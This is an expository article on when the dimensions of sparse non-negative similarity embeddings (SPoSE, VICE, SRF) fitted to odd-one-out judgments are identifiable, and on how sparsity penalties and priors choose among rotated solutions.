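# Identifiability and Labelling of Dimensions in Sparse Similarity Embeddings

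## The odd-one-out model and three ways a dimension can be genuine

A sparse similarity embedding is a table of numbers with one row per object and one column per dimension. The entries, called weights, are never negative, and most are zero or close to it. Psychologists fit such tables to people's judgments of which objects are alike, so that large weights in the same columns indicate that two objects are similar. They then name a column, for example "animal-related" or "metallic", by looking at the objects with the largest weights in it.

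Researchers now use the named columns to study more than the judgments they came from. Contier, Baker and Hebart (2024), in *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system*, used 66 of them to predict brain activity in three people who looked at thousands of photographs, and drew a separate map of the visual cortex for each dimension. Work of this kind assumes that the judgments support these columns over other possible ones and that the names describe what the columns measure. Whether either assumption holds depends on how the tables are made.

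### The task and the objects

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees photographs of three objects, without captions, and picks the one least like the other two. This amounts to choosing the most similar pair. The person doesn't have to use a rating scale or explain the choice, and the third object provides a context for comparing the other two. Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, give the example of a tomato. When the other objects are milk and a table, the tomato goes with the milk because both are food. When they are lipstick and a rock, it may go with the lipstick because both are red, or with the rock because people can throw both.

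The objects come from THINGS, a collection built by Hebart, Dickter and colleagues (2019). They started with about 40,000 English words rated for concreteness and kept the 8,671 nouns that scored at least 4 out of 5. They then removed by hand whatever did not suit a set of object photographs, such as gardens and other places one can walk around in, people in roles like doctor or pilot, dragons, brand names and the moon. After merging synonyms, they kept only the objects that online workers named with the intended word often enough when shown a picture. This left 1,854 objects. The selection matters for what follows, because a property that hardly varies among these objects cannot appear as a dimension, however much it matters to people elsewhere.

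The 1,854 objects form about 1.06 billion triplets, far too many to show to participants. Zheng and colleagues used 1,450,119 judgments on randomly drawn triplets. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) raised the total to 4.70 million judgments from 12,340 participants, still under half a percent of the possible triplets. The model was fitted to 4.10 million of these, in which an average pair of objects appeared about seven times, each time with a different third object and usually before a different person. Seven choices are too few to estimate the similarity of two objects precisely, so the model must also use the judgments of all the other pairs, which it does through the columns.

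### The model

Zheng and colleagues called their model Sparse Positive Similarity Embedding, or SPoSE. It gives object $i$ a weight $x_{if}$ on dimension $f$. The similarity of two objects is the dot product of their rows of weights, found by multiplying their two weights on each dimension and adding the results.

$$S_{ij} = \sum_f x_{if}\,x_{jf}$$

A column adds to the similarity of a pair only if both objects have some weight on it. The probability that a person groups objects $i$ and $j$, and so leaves out $k$, is the exponential of their similarity divided by the sum of the exponentials for all three pairs:

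$$\Pr(i,j) = \frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{e^{S_{ij}} + e^{S_{ik}} + e^{S_{jk}}}$$

Take a beetle, a bison and an abacus, with three dimensions and invented weights:

| Object | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| beetle | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| bison | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| abacus | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Beetle and bison share only dimension 1, and their similarity is 2 × 1 = 2. Beetle and abacus share dimension 2, and bison and abacus share dimension 3, which gives each pair a similarity of 0.5. The exponentials of the three similarities are 7.39, 1.65 and 1.65. Dividing each by their sum gives about 69% for beetle and bison as the pair, and about 15% for each of the other pairs. The model therefore predicts that roughly seven people in ten will choose the abacus as the odd one out.

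Under this rule, only the differences between similarities matter, so raising all three by the same amount leaves the percentages unchanged. The percentages also combine two kinds of disagreement: one person may waver between answers, or different people may judge by different criteria. Zheng and colleagues pooled the choices of all their participants and did not try to separate the two.

Fitting means searching for the non-negative weights that make the following quantity as small as possible:

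$$-\sum_{\text{triplets}} \log \Pr(\text{chosen pair}) \;+\; \lambda \sum_i \sum_f x_{if}, \qquad x_{if} \ge 0$$

The left-hand term, the negative log-likelihood, is larger when the model gave a lower probability to the person's choice. In the example above, it is 0.37 if the person throws out the abacus and 1.87 if the person throws out the beetle. (The formula in the 2019 paper lacks the minus sign, without which the search would reward bad predictions.) The right-hand term is a penalty on the sum of all weights, so a weight stays above zero only if it reduces the left-hand term by more than it adds to the penalty. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and researchers choose the value that best predicts judgments kept out of the fit.

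The search starts from 90 columns of random numbers and changes them in small steps. Many columns shrink to almost nothing, and the researchers discard those. Zheng and colleagues ended up with 49 columns, and a typical object had non-zero weights on 14 of them. Other data sets have given counts from 36, in Hebart, Zheng and colleagues' *Predicting human perceived similarity across a wide range of object categories* (2018), to 66 in 2023.

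The model predicts choices very well. On triplets that many people had judged, it picked the right answer 63.7% of the time, compared with a third for guessing and 67.3% for the best possible predictor, which always names the majority's choice. The predictions depend on the columns only through the dot products, and rotating the axes changes the columns but leaves every dot product the same. A good score is therefore evidence about the similarities, but is not by itself evidence for one set of columns over a rotated set.

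Two later methods fit tables of the same kind. VICE (Variational Interpretable Concept Embeddings), a Bayesian successor from 2022, keeps SPoSE's choice rule but estimates a mean and a spread for every weight instead of a single number, and replaces the penalty with an explicit prior distribution. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) introduced SRF, which first turns the choices into a matrix of similarities by counting how often people kept a pair together when it came up. It then finds the non-negative table whose dot products come closest to that matrix in squared error, with no penalty on the sum of weights.

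### From a column to a name

The fit gives each dimension as a column of 1,854 numbers, one per object, without a label. Researchers usually interpret a dimension by sorting the objects by weight and looking at the photographs at the top.

One of the dimensions that Zheng and colleagues published shows the procedure. They printed the four objects with the highest weights beside the twelve properties that had the most influence in predicting the column. The properties came from an older study in which people had written down what they knew about hundreds of objects ("has a lid", "is smelly"). Zheng and colleagues predicted each column from 5,929 such properties, over the 496 objects that appear in both collections. For this column "made of metal" stood out, and they took the dimension to be about an object's material. They cautioned that such a dimension can also reflect membership of a category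 whose members tend to be made of the same material.

Across the 49 columns, the median correlation between a column and its prediction from the listed properties was 0.58, which corresponds to about a third of the variance. The listed properties therefore leave most of the variance in a typical column unexplained, and a short name will explain even less than they do.

The best-known presentation of the 49 dimensions is *Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgments* (Hebart, Zheng and colleagues, 2020). Both participants and authors have named the dimensions, and people now use these names to refer to them. Contier and colleagues, for example, use "animal-related" as an ordinary name for a dimension, much as one would use "left" for a hemisphere of the brain.

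### What it can mean to have found a dimension

Researchers who report finding a dimension may be making any of several claims, and published work often shifts between them.

A dimension is *identifiable* if the model's assumptions and unlimited data would determine it uniquely, apart from the order of the columns, which is always arbitrary. This is a mathematical question that can be settled without collecting any data. A dimension is *reproducible* if it reappears when the model is refitted, for example from different random starting values. It is *psychologically real* if people use it as a separate dimension when they judge objects, and showing this requires psychological evidence.

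It would be convenient if one of these brought the others with it. None does.

Suppose that every red object in the collection were also round, to the same degree, and that people attended to colour and shape separately. The true table would then have two identical columns. These add exactly as much to every similarity as a single column with weights √2 times as large, but the single column has a smaller sum and therefore a smaller penalty. If the rest of the table is also determined, the model will return one red-and-round dimension. This dimension would be identifiable and reproducible, but no one would think of it as a single property. Only new objects that were red but not round could reveal the mistake.

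In real collections, which are less tidy, the same mechanism produces dimensions that are reproducible without being identifiable. If two columns are nearly alike and each sums to 100, SPoSE can replace them with one that sums to about 141, with a small loss of accuracy. With limited data, the loss is too small to matter. Zheng and colleagues describe this merging and note that data may be unable to separate such similar dimensions anyway. They see an advantage in merging because it makes the embedding more reproducible. A merged column can therefore return at every restart and still split once there are enough judgments. Something like this seems to have happened between the two large fits. Hebart and colleagues reported in 2023 that some earlier mixed dimensions split with the larger data set, and they give plant-related and green as an example.

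Conversely, a dimension that unlimited judgments would identify may not appear reliably in fits to the available data. If only three of the 1,854 objects share a property, they make three pairs, and at seven appearances per pair the 2023 data would hold about twenty trials that bear on it directly. Whether a given fit contains the dimension would then be mostly luck. Even with ample data, the search can get stuck at a local optimum. Mahner and colleagues note that runs of SRF from different starting points can end in different tables that fit about equally well, and SPoSE has the same weakness.

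A dimension can also be real without being either of these things. People seem able to group a tomato with a rock because both are good for throwing, but so few triplets depend on this that the penalty may well remove the dimension. Or suppose people compare fruit by sweetness and by juiciness, and every fruit has a fair amount of both. Tilting the two axes slightly then leaves every weight non-negative, and the tilted columns predict every choice as well as the true ones.

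Of the three claims, psychological reality is the one readers care about most and the one that published descriptions most readily suggest. Riesenhuber (2020) wrote in *How the mind sees the world*, a commentary on the 2020 study, that people share a mental representation built on a small number of meaningful dimensions. Contier and colleagues write that the dimensions "underlie" perceived similarity. A fit to pooled choices gives only weak support for such statements, because it can describe the group without describing any individual in it. The 2023 data show some sign of this. When different people judged the same triplet, the most common answer accounted for about 68% of choices on average, whereas consistency was about 86% when the same person judged it again. The repeats came only 16 to 20 triplets later, so memory may have helped, and Hebart and colleagues treat the 86% as an upper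 bound. Still, the gap is wide enough that individuals may well differ in which dimensions they use or how much weight they give each one.

A fourth claim, that the *label is correct*, differs from the other three because it concerns the word, not the column. A label is a prediction about all 1,854 weights, though the person who chose it may have looked only at the objects with the highest ones. One of the 66 dimensions is labelled "bug-related/non-mammalian/disgusting", which makes three different predictions. An eagle is not a mammal, but few people find it disgusting, and rotten food is disgusting but is not an animal. Whichever of the three descriptions fits the weights best, the other two must be wrong about some objects. A genuine dimension can therefore have a bad label. For example, if the objects at the top of the "metal" column are also all shiny, people may have been judging by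 shininess.

A fitting label doesn't prove that a dimension is genuine. Mahner and colleagues warn that if a researcher allows SRF more columns than the data support, the extra columns can fit noise or sampling accidents and still appear to have a coherent meaning. Someone who sorts the objects by their values on such a column may find it as easy to name as any other.

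## Why similarities allow rotation and when non-negativity forbids it

Unlimited judgments and a correct model would give the exact similarity of every pair of objects. The dimensions are then identifiable if only one table of non-negative weights produces those similarities, ignoring the order of its columns.

The table is a matrix $W$ with a row for each of $n$ objects and a column for each of $r$ dimensions. The dot products of its rows form the similarity matrix $S = WW^\top$, where $W^\top$ is $W$ with its rows and columns swapped.

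### The freedom to rotate

A rotation is an $r \times r$ matrix $Q$ with $QQ^\top = I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves any table as it was. Mirror images and reorderings of the columns satisfy the same equation and count as rotations here. Multiplying $W$ by $Q$ gives every object a new list of weights, but

$$(WQ)(WQ)^\top = W\,QQ^\top W^\top = WW^\top .$$

Rotating $W$ to $WQ$ leaves every similarity and predicted choice unchanged, so more judgments can't distinguish the two. Something else has to select the axes, such as the ban on negative weights, a penalty or prior, or data on how individuals differ.

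The matrix $Q$ has $r^2$ entries. The equation $QQ^\top = I$ puts $r(r+1)/2$ restrictions on them, because each of the $r$ rows must have length one and each pair of rows must be at right angles. This leaves $r(r-1)/2$ free numbers, one angle for each pair of dimensions. An embedding with 49 dimensions has 1,176 such angles, and one with 66 has 2,145. Krone and Kubjas (2019), in *Uniqueness of nonnegative matrix factorizations by rigidity theory*, give the same count for frameworks of rigid bars, whose lengths don't change when the framework is rotated. A table of 1,854 objects by 49 dimensions holds 90,846 weights, so exact similarities would determine nearly everything about it, but the remaining 1,176 angles are enough to change every column.

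Most of the mathematical literature is about factoring a matrix into two different non-negative tables. For example, a matrix of word counts can be split into a table of topics and a table of how much of each topic a document contains. This ordinary factorization allows more freedom than a similarity embedding does. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* that one can insert any invertible matrix and its inverse between the two tables without changing their product. One can, for instance, double a column in one table and halve it in the other. A similarity embedding is a symmetric factorization, with the same table on both sides, so doubling a column would quadruple its contribution to every similarity. Its columns therefore have a fixed scale, and only rotations remain. Because of this difference, theorems about ordinary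 factorization don't automatically apply to similarity embeddings, or vice versa.

### What choices leave open besides rotation

Odd-one-out choices do not fully determine the matrix $S$, because SPoSE's choice rule uses only differences between similarities. Adding a column in which every object has the same weight $c$ raises every similarity by $c^2$ and changes no prediction. Unlimited choices determine the difference between any two similarities that share an object. Chaining these differences gives the similarities of all pairs, up to a single constant added to all of them.

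The constant need not sit in a column of its own. Suppose the collection contains only animals and tools:

| Object | Table 1 | Table 2 |
|---|---|---|
| any animal | (1, 0) | (1.5, 0.5) |
| any tool | (0, 1) | (0.5, 1.5) |

In Table 1, two animals have a similarity of 1, and an animal and a tool have a similarity of 0. In Table 2, these values are 2.5 and 1.5. The difference is 1 in both tables, so they predict the same choices, even though no object has both dimensions in Table 1 and every object has both in Table 2. SPoSE's penalty would favor Table 1 because its entries have the smaller sum. If the number of columns is fixed, the similarities can shift by a constant like this only if some weighted sum of the columns is the same for every object, as the plain sum is here.

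SRF doesn't have this freedom, because it fits the proportion of times that people kept a pair together, and adding a constant would worsen the fit. But people keep one of the three pairs in each triplet, so these proportions average about a third, and the columns have to reproduce that baseline as well as the differences between pairs.

Choices also provide no direct information about an object's similarity to itself, which is the sum of its squared weights, because no triplet contains the same object twice. One can often calculate this value from the similarities between different objects. If three objects share a dimension with weights $a$, $b$ and $c$, the dimension contributes $ab$, $ac$ and $bc$ to their similarities, and these three products determine the weights. If only two objects share it, the data determine only the product $ab$, so doubling $a$ and halving $b$ would not change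 any prediction. A dimension that belongs to a single object has no effect on the choices. In general, one can calculate a missing self-similarity from two separate groups of $r$ other objects, provided that the similarities between the groups form an invertible matrix. With 1,854 objects and 49 dimensions, there are many such groups, except where very few objects load on a dimension. Mahner and colleagues write SRF's equations as if self-similarities had been observed, so for odd-one-out data these values must come from a source other than the choices.

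From here on, we assume that all of $S$ is known, including the constant and the self-similarities. This gives the method more information than it actually has, but rotation is still a problem.

### Three objects in two dimensions

Suppose the weights of three objects, A, B and C, form arrows of length one at 20, 45 and 70 degrees from the first axis. Their similarities are the cosines of the angles between them: 0.91 for A and B, 0.91 for B and C, and 0.64 for A and C. Turning the axes changes the weights but not the angles between the arrows, so the similarities stay the same.

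| Object | Original axes | Axes turned 20° towards the objects | Axes turned 20° the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.94, 0.34) | (1.00, 0.00) | (0.77, 0.64) |
| B | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.91, 0.42) | (0.42, 0.91) |
| C | (0.34, 0.94) | (0.64, 0.77) | (0.00, 1.00) |

Any rotation of up to 20 degrees in either direction keeps all the weights non-negative. Beyond that, A gets a negative weight in one direction and C does in the other. The total range is 40 degrees because the arrows span 50 degrees and the axes are 90 degrees apart.

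The three objects keep the same order on each dimension in all three cases, so a researcher who names the first dimension after its top object will probably choose the same name each time. But C has a substantial weight on that dimension in one table and none in another, so the researcher can't tell from the similarities whether C has the property the dimension is named for.

Now suppose that one object lies at 0 degrees and another at 90. Any rotation, however small, gives one of them a negative coordinate, so the only change still allowed is swapping the two axes. Adding objects between them would change nothing, because only the outermost objects limit the rotation. A two-dimensional table is therefore unique, apart from the order of its dimensions, exactly when each dimension has an object with a positive value on it and zero on the other. *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix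 Factorization* (Gillis and Rajkó, 2022) gives the same rule for ordinary factorization, where both tables must satisfy it.

Non-negativity alone does not always remove the continuous rotational freedom, as the three objects above show. *Low-Rank Dependence Decomposition via Accelerated Symmetric Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2026) states that it does, leaving only reordering. The paper's next sentence adds a condition on how the objects are scattered, and the claim is false without it. Repeated runs of SRF can therefore end in different tables for reasons other than local optima. In the three-object example, there are no separate optima because a continuous range of tables fits equally well.

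### The general condition

The two-dimensional rule is a special case of a condition that holds for any number of dimensions. Assume that no column of $W$ is a weighted sum of the others, which means that $S$ has rank $r$. Let $V$ be any other table with $r$ columns and $VV^\top = S$. The columns of both tables span the same space, namely that of the columns of $S$, so $V = WM$ for some $r \times r$ matrix $M$. Then

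$$W\,MM^\top W^\top = WW^\top .$$

Because no column of $W$ is redundant, $W$ cancels on the left and $W^\top$ on the right, leaving $MM^\top = I$, so $M$ is a rotation. *Orthogonal symmetric non-negative matrix factorization under the stochastic block model* (2016) contains the same result as a lemma.

Every alternative table is therefore a rotation of $W$, and the question of uniqueness comes down to signs. *The solution is unique up to order if and only if no rotation other than a reordering keeps every weight non-negative.*

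In three dimensions, this is like the corner of a room. The axes are the three edges that meet at right angles, and the objects are arrows pointing from the corner into the room. The table is unique if the corner fits around the arrows in only one way. *On Mixed Memberships and Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (2016) states the condition in nearly these terms and credits it to *Non-Negative matrix factorization revisited*, by Huang, Sidiropoulos and Swami, which covers both symmetric and ordinary factorization. The if-and-only-if version applies to symmetric factorization at full rank, the case that matters for embeddings.

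The corner may be unable to move even slightly and still fit in a second, distant position. An example from Pan and Doshi-Velez (2016), in *A Characterization of the Non-Uniqueness of Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, has six objects and three dimensions:

| Object | Original weights | Rotated weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0, 1) |
| 2 | (1, 0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5, 1) |
| 3 | (1, 0, 0.5) | (0, 1, 0.5) |
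| 4 | (0.5, 0, 1) | (0.5, 1, 0) |
| 5 | (0, 0.5, 1) | (1, 0.5, 0) |
| 6 | (0, 1, 0.5) | (1, 0, 0.5) |

Each new weight is 1 minus the old one, so object 6 goes from (0, 1, 0.5) to (1, 0, 0.5). If the first dimension had been "metallic", its replacement would be "non-metallic", and the similarities would be exactly the same. The rotation is a half-turn around the line on which all three weights are equal. For $r$ dimensions, such a half-turn replaces each weight $x$ of an object with $2s/r - x$, where $s$ is the sum of the object's weights. The new weights are all non-negative if no old weight exceeds $2/r$ of its object's sum. Gillis and Rajkó report a case with four dimensions and six objects in which each object loads on two dimensions, and there too every dimension turns into its complement.

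This half-turn would probably make some weights negative in any large embedding. In the 2019 embedding, an object typically has non-zero weights on 14 of the 49 dimensions, so its largest weight is at least 1/14 of their sum, or about 7%. The half-turn keeps weights non-negative only if none exceeds 2/49 of the sum, or about 4%. Other distant solutions may still exist. Krone and Kubjas distinguish local uniqueness, which means that no other solution lies nearby, from global uniqueness, and give a computable test that can often determine whether a solution is locally unique. They extend their results to symmetric factorizations whose number of columns equals the rank.

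### Pure objects and scattered objects

*Separability* is the simplest condition that can be checked from the table without trying out rotations. It requires each dimension to have at least one object that loads on it alone. Donoho and Stodden introduced it to the field in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* (2004).

In a symmetric factorization, rotating an object that loads only on dimension $f$ gives a positive multiple of row $f$ of $Q$. The rotated loadings must stay non-negative, so row $f$ can't contain a negative number. If every dimension has such a pure object, $Q$ has no negative entries. Its rows are also orthogonal, and two non-negative rows can be orthogonal only if they are never positive in the same column. Since $Q$ has $r$ rows and $r$ columns, each row has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1, and $Q$ only reorders the columns.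 The corresponding theorem for ordinary factorization requires both tables to be separable.

Separability is a demanding condition for everyday objects, because it requires a pure object for each of the table's 49 or 66 dimensions. A pure object for "metallic" would have no weight on any other dimension, such as those for its shape, its use or the place where people keep it.

The *sufficiently scattered condition* asks for less. Imagine looking straight into the corner of the room, along the line on which all weights are equal. The three walls appear as a triangle, and the largest circle inside it touches the middle of each side. Separability requires objects at all three tips of the triangle. The sufficiently scattered condition requires only that the region spanned by the objects covers the circle, and in addition that this region fits into no other right-angled corner. For $r$ dimensions,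 the cone that takes the place of the circle is

$$\mathcal{C} = \Big\{x \;:\; \sum_f x_f \ge \sqrt{r-1}\;\lVert x \rVert \Big\},$$

where $\lVert x \rVert$ is the length of $x$. In the example with six objects and three dimensions, the objects form a hexagon that just covers the circle. The hexagon also fits into a second triangle, turned by 180 degrees, so the additional requirement fails.

Huang and his co-authors proved that an ordinary factorization of full rank is unique if both of its tables are sufficiently scattered. Vu Thanh (2024), in *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations*, considers it unlikely that both tables will meet this condition in practice, because often only one of them is sparse. A symmetric factorization has only one table to check. The requirement that no other right-angled corner contains the objects is exactly the condition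 for uniqueness derived above, so the objects don't strictly need to cover the circle.

Four objects are enough to show this. Give them the weights (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0.5). No object has weight only on the third dimension, and the region they span misses part of the circle. The first two objects have zero similarity, so they share no dimension in any non-negative table. Since there are only three dimensions, at least one of these two objects must have weight on just one. Suppose the first object does, and the second is spread over the other two. The third object is the first plus a vector at right angles to the first two objects. On the two dimensions the second object uses, this vector must have one positive and one negative weight. The first object has zero weight on both, so the third object would have a negative weight. The same argument with the fourth object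 rules out the reverse case, so the table is unique.

Checking the sufficiently scattered condition is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently for every large table, but some of its consequences are easy to check. According to Vu Thanh, each dimension must have at least $r-1$ objects with zero weight on it, or 48 in an embedding with 49 dimensions. If objects load on 14 of the 49 dimensions on average, the average column has about 1,300 zeros among 1,854 objects, well above this minimum. Passing this check is only weak evidence that the full condition holds, because the zeros also have to be in the right places.

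For ordinary factorization, Fu, Huang and Sidiropoulos (2017), in *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, avoid part of the problem by choosing, among all exact solutions, one that minimizes the determinant of $W^\top W$, a measure of the volume that the columns of $W$ span. With the other table scaled as they specify, it is enough for that table to be sufficiently scattered. This method doesn't help with similarity embeddings, because rotating $W$ leaves the determinant unchanged, so all the candidate tables have the same volume.

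### Nested dimensions

There is one pattern that rules out uniqueness and is easy to look for. Suppose that every object with some weight on "fruit" also has some weight on "food", so that the support of one dimension lies inside the support of the other. Let $a_i$ be the weight of object $i$ on food and $b_i$ its weight on fruit, and turn this pair of columns by an angle $\theta$:

$$a_i' = a_i\cos\theta - b_i\sin\theta, \qquad b_i' = a_i\sin\theta + b_i\cos\theta .$$

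For angles between 0 and 90 degrees, the new fruit column can't become negative. The new food column can become negative only for objects with some weight on fruit. It stays non-negative as long as $\tan\theta$ is no larger than the smallest ratio $a_i/b_i$ among these objects. They all have some weight on food too, so this ratio is positive and a small rotation is always possible.

| Object | Food, fruit | After a turn of 26.6° |
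|---|---|---|
| bread | (1, 0) | (0.89, 0.45) |
| apple | (1, 1) | (0.45, 1.34) |
| lemon | (0.5, 1) | (0, 1.12) |

The three similarities are 1, 0.5 and 1.5 in both tables. After the rotation, the second column covers all the food, with fruit at the top, and the first is something like "food other than lemons". The rotated table also has a smaller sum of weights, 4.25 against 4.5, so minimizing SPoSE's penalty would select it over the original, even though its columns are harder to name.

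Gillis and Rajkó prove the corresponding result for ordinary factorization by subtracting a little of the narrow column from the broad one and compensating in the other table, so the narrow column can stay unchanged. In a symmetric factorization, the same table appears on both sides, so both columns change together and neither is identifiable. Some of people's concepts are broader than others, and the model allows its dimensions to differ in the same way.

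Rotating the food and fruit columns leaves all other columns unchanged, so a table may have some dimensions that are fixed and others that are not. Gillis and Rajkó call this *partial identifiability*, and they give conditions under which a single column is unique. For similarities, let $p$ be a pure object for dimension $f$. Objects without any weight on $f$ have zero similarity to $p$, so in any alternative table they have no weight on any column where $p$ has weight. If $p$ had weight on two or more columns, at most $r-2$ would be left for these objects. So if describing them takes all $r-1$ other dimensions, $p$ has weight on only one column, and this column is the old dimension $f$ with its old weights. The food dimension fails this condition when fruit lies inside it, because objects with no weight on food then have none on fruit either.

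A table with no nested supports may still not be unique. In both examples where the dimensions turned into their opposites, no support lay inside another.

### Noise, small weights and surplus columns

All of this assumes exact similarities, but the freedom to rotate remains when they are noisy. If a rotation keeps a fitted table non-negative, the rotated table fits the noisy data exactly as well as the original, and only a penalty or prior can favour one over the other.

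Noise does weaken the guarantee of uniqueness, because a slightly wrong table may be good enough. If the axes are turned by 5 degrees in the earlier example of objects at 0 and 90 degrees, one object gets a weight of −0.09. Setting that weight to zero raises the similarity of the two objects from 0 to 0.09. In a triplet whose similarities were all zero, the probability that people group these two then rises from 33.3% to 35.3%. A pair appears about seven times in the 2023 data, which gives a sampling error of about 18 percentage points, so we could detect the difference only by combining evidence from many pairs.

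Methods that agree on exact data can also give different results on noisy data. *Maximum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Vu Thanh and Gillis, 2026) compares two criteria for ordinary factorization, one that minimizes the volume of one table and one that maximizes the volume of the other. On exact data the two are equivalent, and both have a unique solution under the same scattering condition. The paper also tests them on hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths of light for each pixel. With a strong weight on volume, the minimizing criterion reduced a whole column to zero in one data set, while the maximizing criterion assigned each pixel to a single material in another.

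The theorems also depend on exact zeros, so small weights can change what they allow. If an object has a weight of 0.01 on one dimension and 1 on another, it permits a turn of about half a degree, where a true zero would permit none. Rounding such weights to zero can make a table look more tightly fixed than it is. A small weight can also forbid a turn, but in practice nearly nested dimensions are about as loose as nested ones. For example, one ornament with a little weight on fruit and none on food would forbid the turn in the table above, because the turn would make one of its weights slightly negative. Setting that weight to zero would barely worsen the fit.

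Surplus columns allow more rotations. An empty column can be rotated with any other column, because its empty support lies inside every other support. For example, the rotation can split a column $a$ into $0.8a$ and $0.6a$, which leaves the similarities unchanged because $0.64 + 0.36 = 1$. Pan and Doshi-Velez describe a further ambiguity in ordinary factorization when the number of columns exceeds the rank. In their example, a feature present in every observation can be divided between two parts in any proportion. Refitting experiments are needed to determine how much harm a wrong number of dimensions does in real fits.

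It is unclear whether anyone has checked these conditions on a published embedding of objects. The closest evidence comes from simulations in which Mahner and colleagues built similarity matrices from known tables and used SRF to recover the tables. Recovery was accurate when most objects loaded on few dimensions and declined as the weights became more diffuse. We would expect this pattern if pure or nearly pure objects fix the axes, but the simulations don't show whether the errors came from rotation or from a search that stopped at a poor solution.

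A partial check would take little computation. One could list all pairs of columns with nested or nearly nested supports, using several thresholds for what counts as zero, and calculate how far each pair can rotate. One could also have a computer search for rotations that keep the whole table non-negative. Finding one that does more than reorder the dimensions would prove that they are not unique, but a failed search would be inconclusive because it may have missed such a rotation.

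## What sparsity penalties and priors decide

Even when non-negativity allows the embedding to be rotated, each SPoSE or VICE fit returns only one table. SPoSE's penalty or VICE's prior determines which one, apart from the effect of the random starting values.

### How a penalty on the sum picks the axes

A penalty can favor one rotation of the table over another only if its value changes when the axes turn. The sum of squared weights stays the same, because each object's squared weights add up to the squared length of its vector, which rotation preserves. The plain sum of weights can change. For an object at (1, 0) it is 1, but if the axes turn 45 degrees so that the object's weights become (0.71, 0.71), it rises to 1.41.

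Objects A, B and C are again at 20, 45 and 70 degrees, and their six weights add up to 3.98. The sum falls to 3.74 if we turn the axes until A lies on the first one, or the other way until C lies on the second. The sum of the squared weights is 3 in every position.

This happens because rotating a table rotates its list of column totals in the same way, which keeps the sum of their squares fixed. The plain sum is then smallest when the totals are most unequal. In the example, they go from 1.99 and 1.99 to 2.55 and 1.19. In two dimensions, turning away from balance in either direction makes the totals more unequal, so the minimum always lies at an end of the permitted range, where at least one object has a zero. But the penalty directly rewards a broad column next to a narrow one. This is also why it selected the harder-to-name version of the food and fruit columns, where the totals went from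 2.5 and 2 to 2.91 and 1.34 while the number of zeros stayed the same.

The penalty is the same for the two extreme positions of A, B and C, so it gives no reason to prefer either. But a researcher would conclude from the first that C combines two properties, and from the second that A does.

Exact ties are unlikely in real data, but the axes still depend partly on how many objects of each kind the collection happens to contain. If we add a second object identical to A, the sum is 4.74 when the A objects are pure and 5.15 when C is, so the penalty puts an axis through A, even though the similarities among the original three objects haven't changed. In THINGS, the number of objects of each kind depends on which English nouns survived the selection.

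In a real fit, the penalty also shrinks the weights, so the SPoSE table is only approximately a rotation of the best-fitting one.

### Why duplicate columns merge

The same arithmetic explains why SPoSE merges duplicate columns and so empties many of those it starts with. Splitting a column $v$ into $av$ and $bv$, with $a, b \ge 0$ and $a^2 + b^2 = 1$, leaves the similarities unchanged but multiplies the column's penalty by $a + b$. This factor is 1 only if one of the two columns is empty, and is largest for an equal split. A penalty on squares would be the same for every split, so it would not favour merging.

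Zheng and colleagues call the choice of penalty critical for this behaviour. They also calculate that if two similar columns differ by $\Delta$, replacing them with their sum divided by √2 changes the similarity matrix by $\tfrac12 \Delta\Delta^\top$. SPoSE merges the columns if doing so reduces the penalty by more than it worsens the fit.

### Two priors

A penalty can be read as an assumption about which weights are probable before anyone has seen the judgments. SPoSE's penalty corresponds to an exponential prior, under which a weight $x$ has density $\lambda e^{-\lambda x}$ and larger weights are less probable. The negative logarithm of this density is $\lambda x$ plus a constant, so the table with the smallest penalized loss is also the most probable table given the data and this prior.

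Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues (2022), in *VICE*, objected to this prior. They looked at the histograms of weights in the two most important SPoSE dimensions and found a spike at zero with a wide, low slab of larger values, which doesn't look exponential. They also argued that whether a dimension applies to an object at all is a separate matter from how strongly it applies, and that a single λ can't control both. A λ large enough to remove the irrelevant weights also shrinks the important ones. They therefore gave each weight a *spike-and-slab* prior, a mixture of a narrow and a wide normal distribution:

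$$p(x) = \pi\,\mathcal N(x;\,0,\,\sigma_{\text{spike}}^2) + (1-\pi)\,\mathcal N(x;\,0,\,\sigma_{\text{slab}}^2)$$

The default settings are $\sigma_{\text{spike}} = 0.25$, $\sigma_{\text{slab}} = 1$ and $\pi = 0.5$. The settings that gave the best predictions on THINGS were 0.125, 0.5 and 0.6, respectively. Both distributions are centred on zero, and VICE sets negative values to zero before it computes similarities, so half of all weights are exactly zero under this prior.

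The histograms are weaker evidence than they look, because they show two columns of one fitted table, and a rotated table with the same similarities would have had different histograms. They are still some evidence, because a spike and slab appeared despite the exponential prior.

What does the new prior do to the axes? With the default settings, the logarithm of the density is

$$\log p(x) = \text{constant} - \frac{x^2}{2} + \log\!\left(1 + 4e^{-7.5x^2}\right).$$

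The middle term is a squared penalty, which rotation doesn't change. Only the last term can select axes. It adds a bonus for small weights, which is 1.61 at zero, about half that at 0.4 and almost nothing at 0.8. The spike-and-slab prior therefore favours having many weights close to zero, whereas the exponential prior favours unequal column totals.

For A, B and C the two priors agree. The bonus adds up to 2.15 in the original position and 2.55 at either extreme, so there is again a tie. They can also disagree. Suppose that one object has an arrow of length 2.5 and two others, 50 degrees away, have arrows of length 1. The sum of weights is 5.32 if the long arrow lies on an axis and 5.52 if the two short ones do, so the exponential prior favours the long arrow. The bonus is 2.04 in the first case and 3.22 in the second, so the spike-and-slab prior favours the short ones. Two researchers with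 the same exact similarities could thus report different dimensions because they chose different priors. (VICE doesn't simply look for the most probable table, so this calculation gives the preference of its prior and not necessarily the result of a fit.)

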